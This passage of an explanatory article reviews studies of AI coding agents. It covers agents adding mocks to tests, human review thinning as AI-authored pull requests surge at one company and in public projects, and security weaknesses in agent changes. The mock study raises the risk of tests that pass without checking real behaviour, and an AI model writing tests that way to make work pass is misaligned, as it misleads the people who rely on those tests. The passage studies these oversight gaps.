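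Agents' tests also tend to use more mocks. A mock stands in for something the program needs, such as a mail server, and makes tests faster and more predictable. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined more than 1.2 million commits made in 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories. Agents changed tests in 23 per cent of their commits, compared with 13 per cent for other authors. When agents changed tests, they added mocks 36 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for other authors.

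A test with a mock shows that a program works with the mock, which may behave differently from the component it replaces. For example, if a mock mail server accepts every connection, the test passes whether or not the program checks the real server's certificate. But mocks are often the right choice. Hora and Robbes counted them without measuring how many faults the tests missed. They also identified agent commits by their labels, so they missed some.

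### Review at a company that doubled its output

Sumner could watch one project closely for 11 days, but most companies have to review a steady stream of smaller changes from many people. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, Hao He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

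| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that people merged | 91% | 85% |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times its level in early 2025, and by the end the company had labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored. Only part of the increase is clearly due to AI. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month, their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable case because it did not limit spending on AI tools.

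The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that no other person reviewed also rose, from 11 to 32 per cent, so the number of unreviewed pull requests grew roughly ninefold. Hao He and colleagues found that many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment.

They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones (reverts) fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but the number of faults can grow even when the share is stable. They estimate that reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 while total pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.8, so developers undid more changes even though the share fell.

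Neither rate is a good measure of security. The merge rate depends on how strict reviewers are, and a project that stopped reviewing could merge everything. A revert happens only after somebody notices a problem, and a missing certificate check can go unnoticed for years because the program seems to work normally. Until someone discovered it, the xz backdoor would have counted as a successful change. Hao He and colleagues themselves say that these measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems.

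Public projects also show signs of less human attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations, mostly AI developers, with at least 54,000 merged pull requests each quarter. Over time, human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on both AI-labelled and other work. In a typical quarter, the share of pull requests that another person formally reviewed was 8.1 percentage points lower for AI work. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it.

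*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that 79 per cent of the merged pull requests people had made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors who owned little of a project's code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents got more comments than human ones, although they were merged faster on average. People may examine changes submitted by an agent more closely than changes a colleague made with an agent's help.

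### Measuring security faults directly

One scan flagged 38.9 per cent of 4,022 agent pull requests for security weaknesses. Most of the weaknesses were unpinned installs, commands that fetch the newest version of a package instead of a fixed one. An unpinned install does no harm until somebody publishes a bad version, as happened with Cline. People often write such commands too, so the percentage can't show that agents are less careful unless the same scan also covers human pull requests.

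Agents and people have been compared directly on a related fault, choosing package versions with known vulnerabilities. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) cites a study in which agents did this 2.46 per cent of the time in their pull requests, compared with 1.64 per cent for people. Overall, the agents' changes made projects' dependencies less secure, while people's changes made them more secure. The agents' rate is 50 per cent higher, but the difference is only about eight cases in a thousand. A project can catch most of these by automatically checking each version against a public list of vulnerabilities, whoever chose it. The comparison also covers only flaws in other people's packages, so it doesn't show whether agents introduce more security faults in the code they write themselves.
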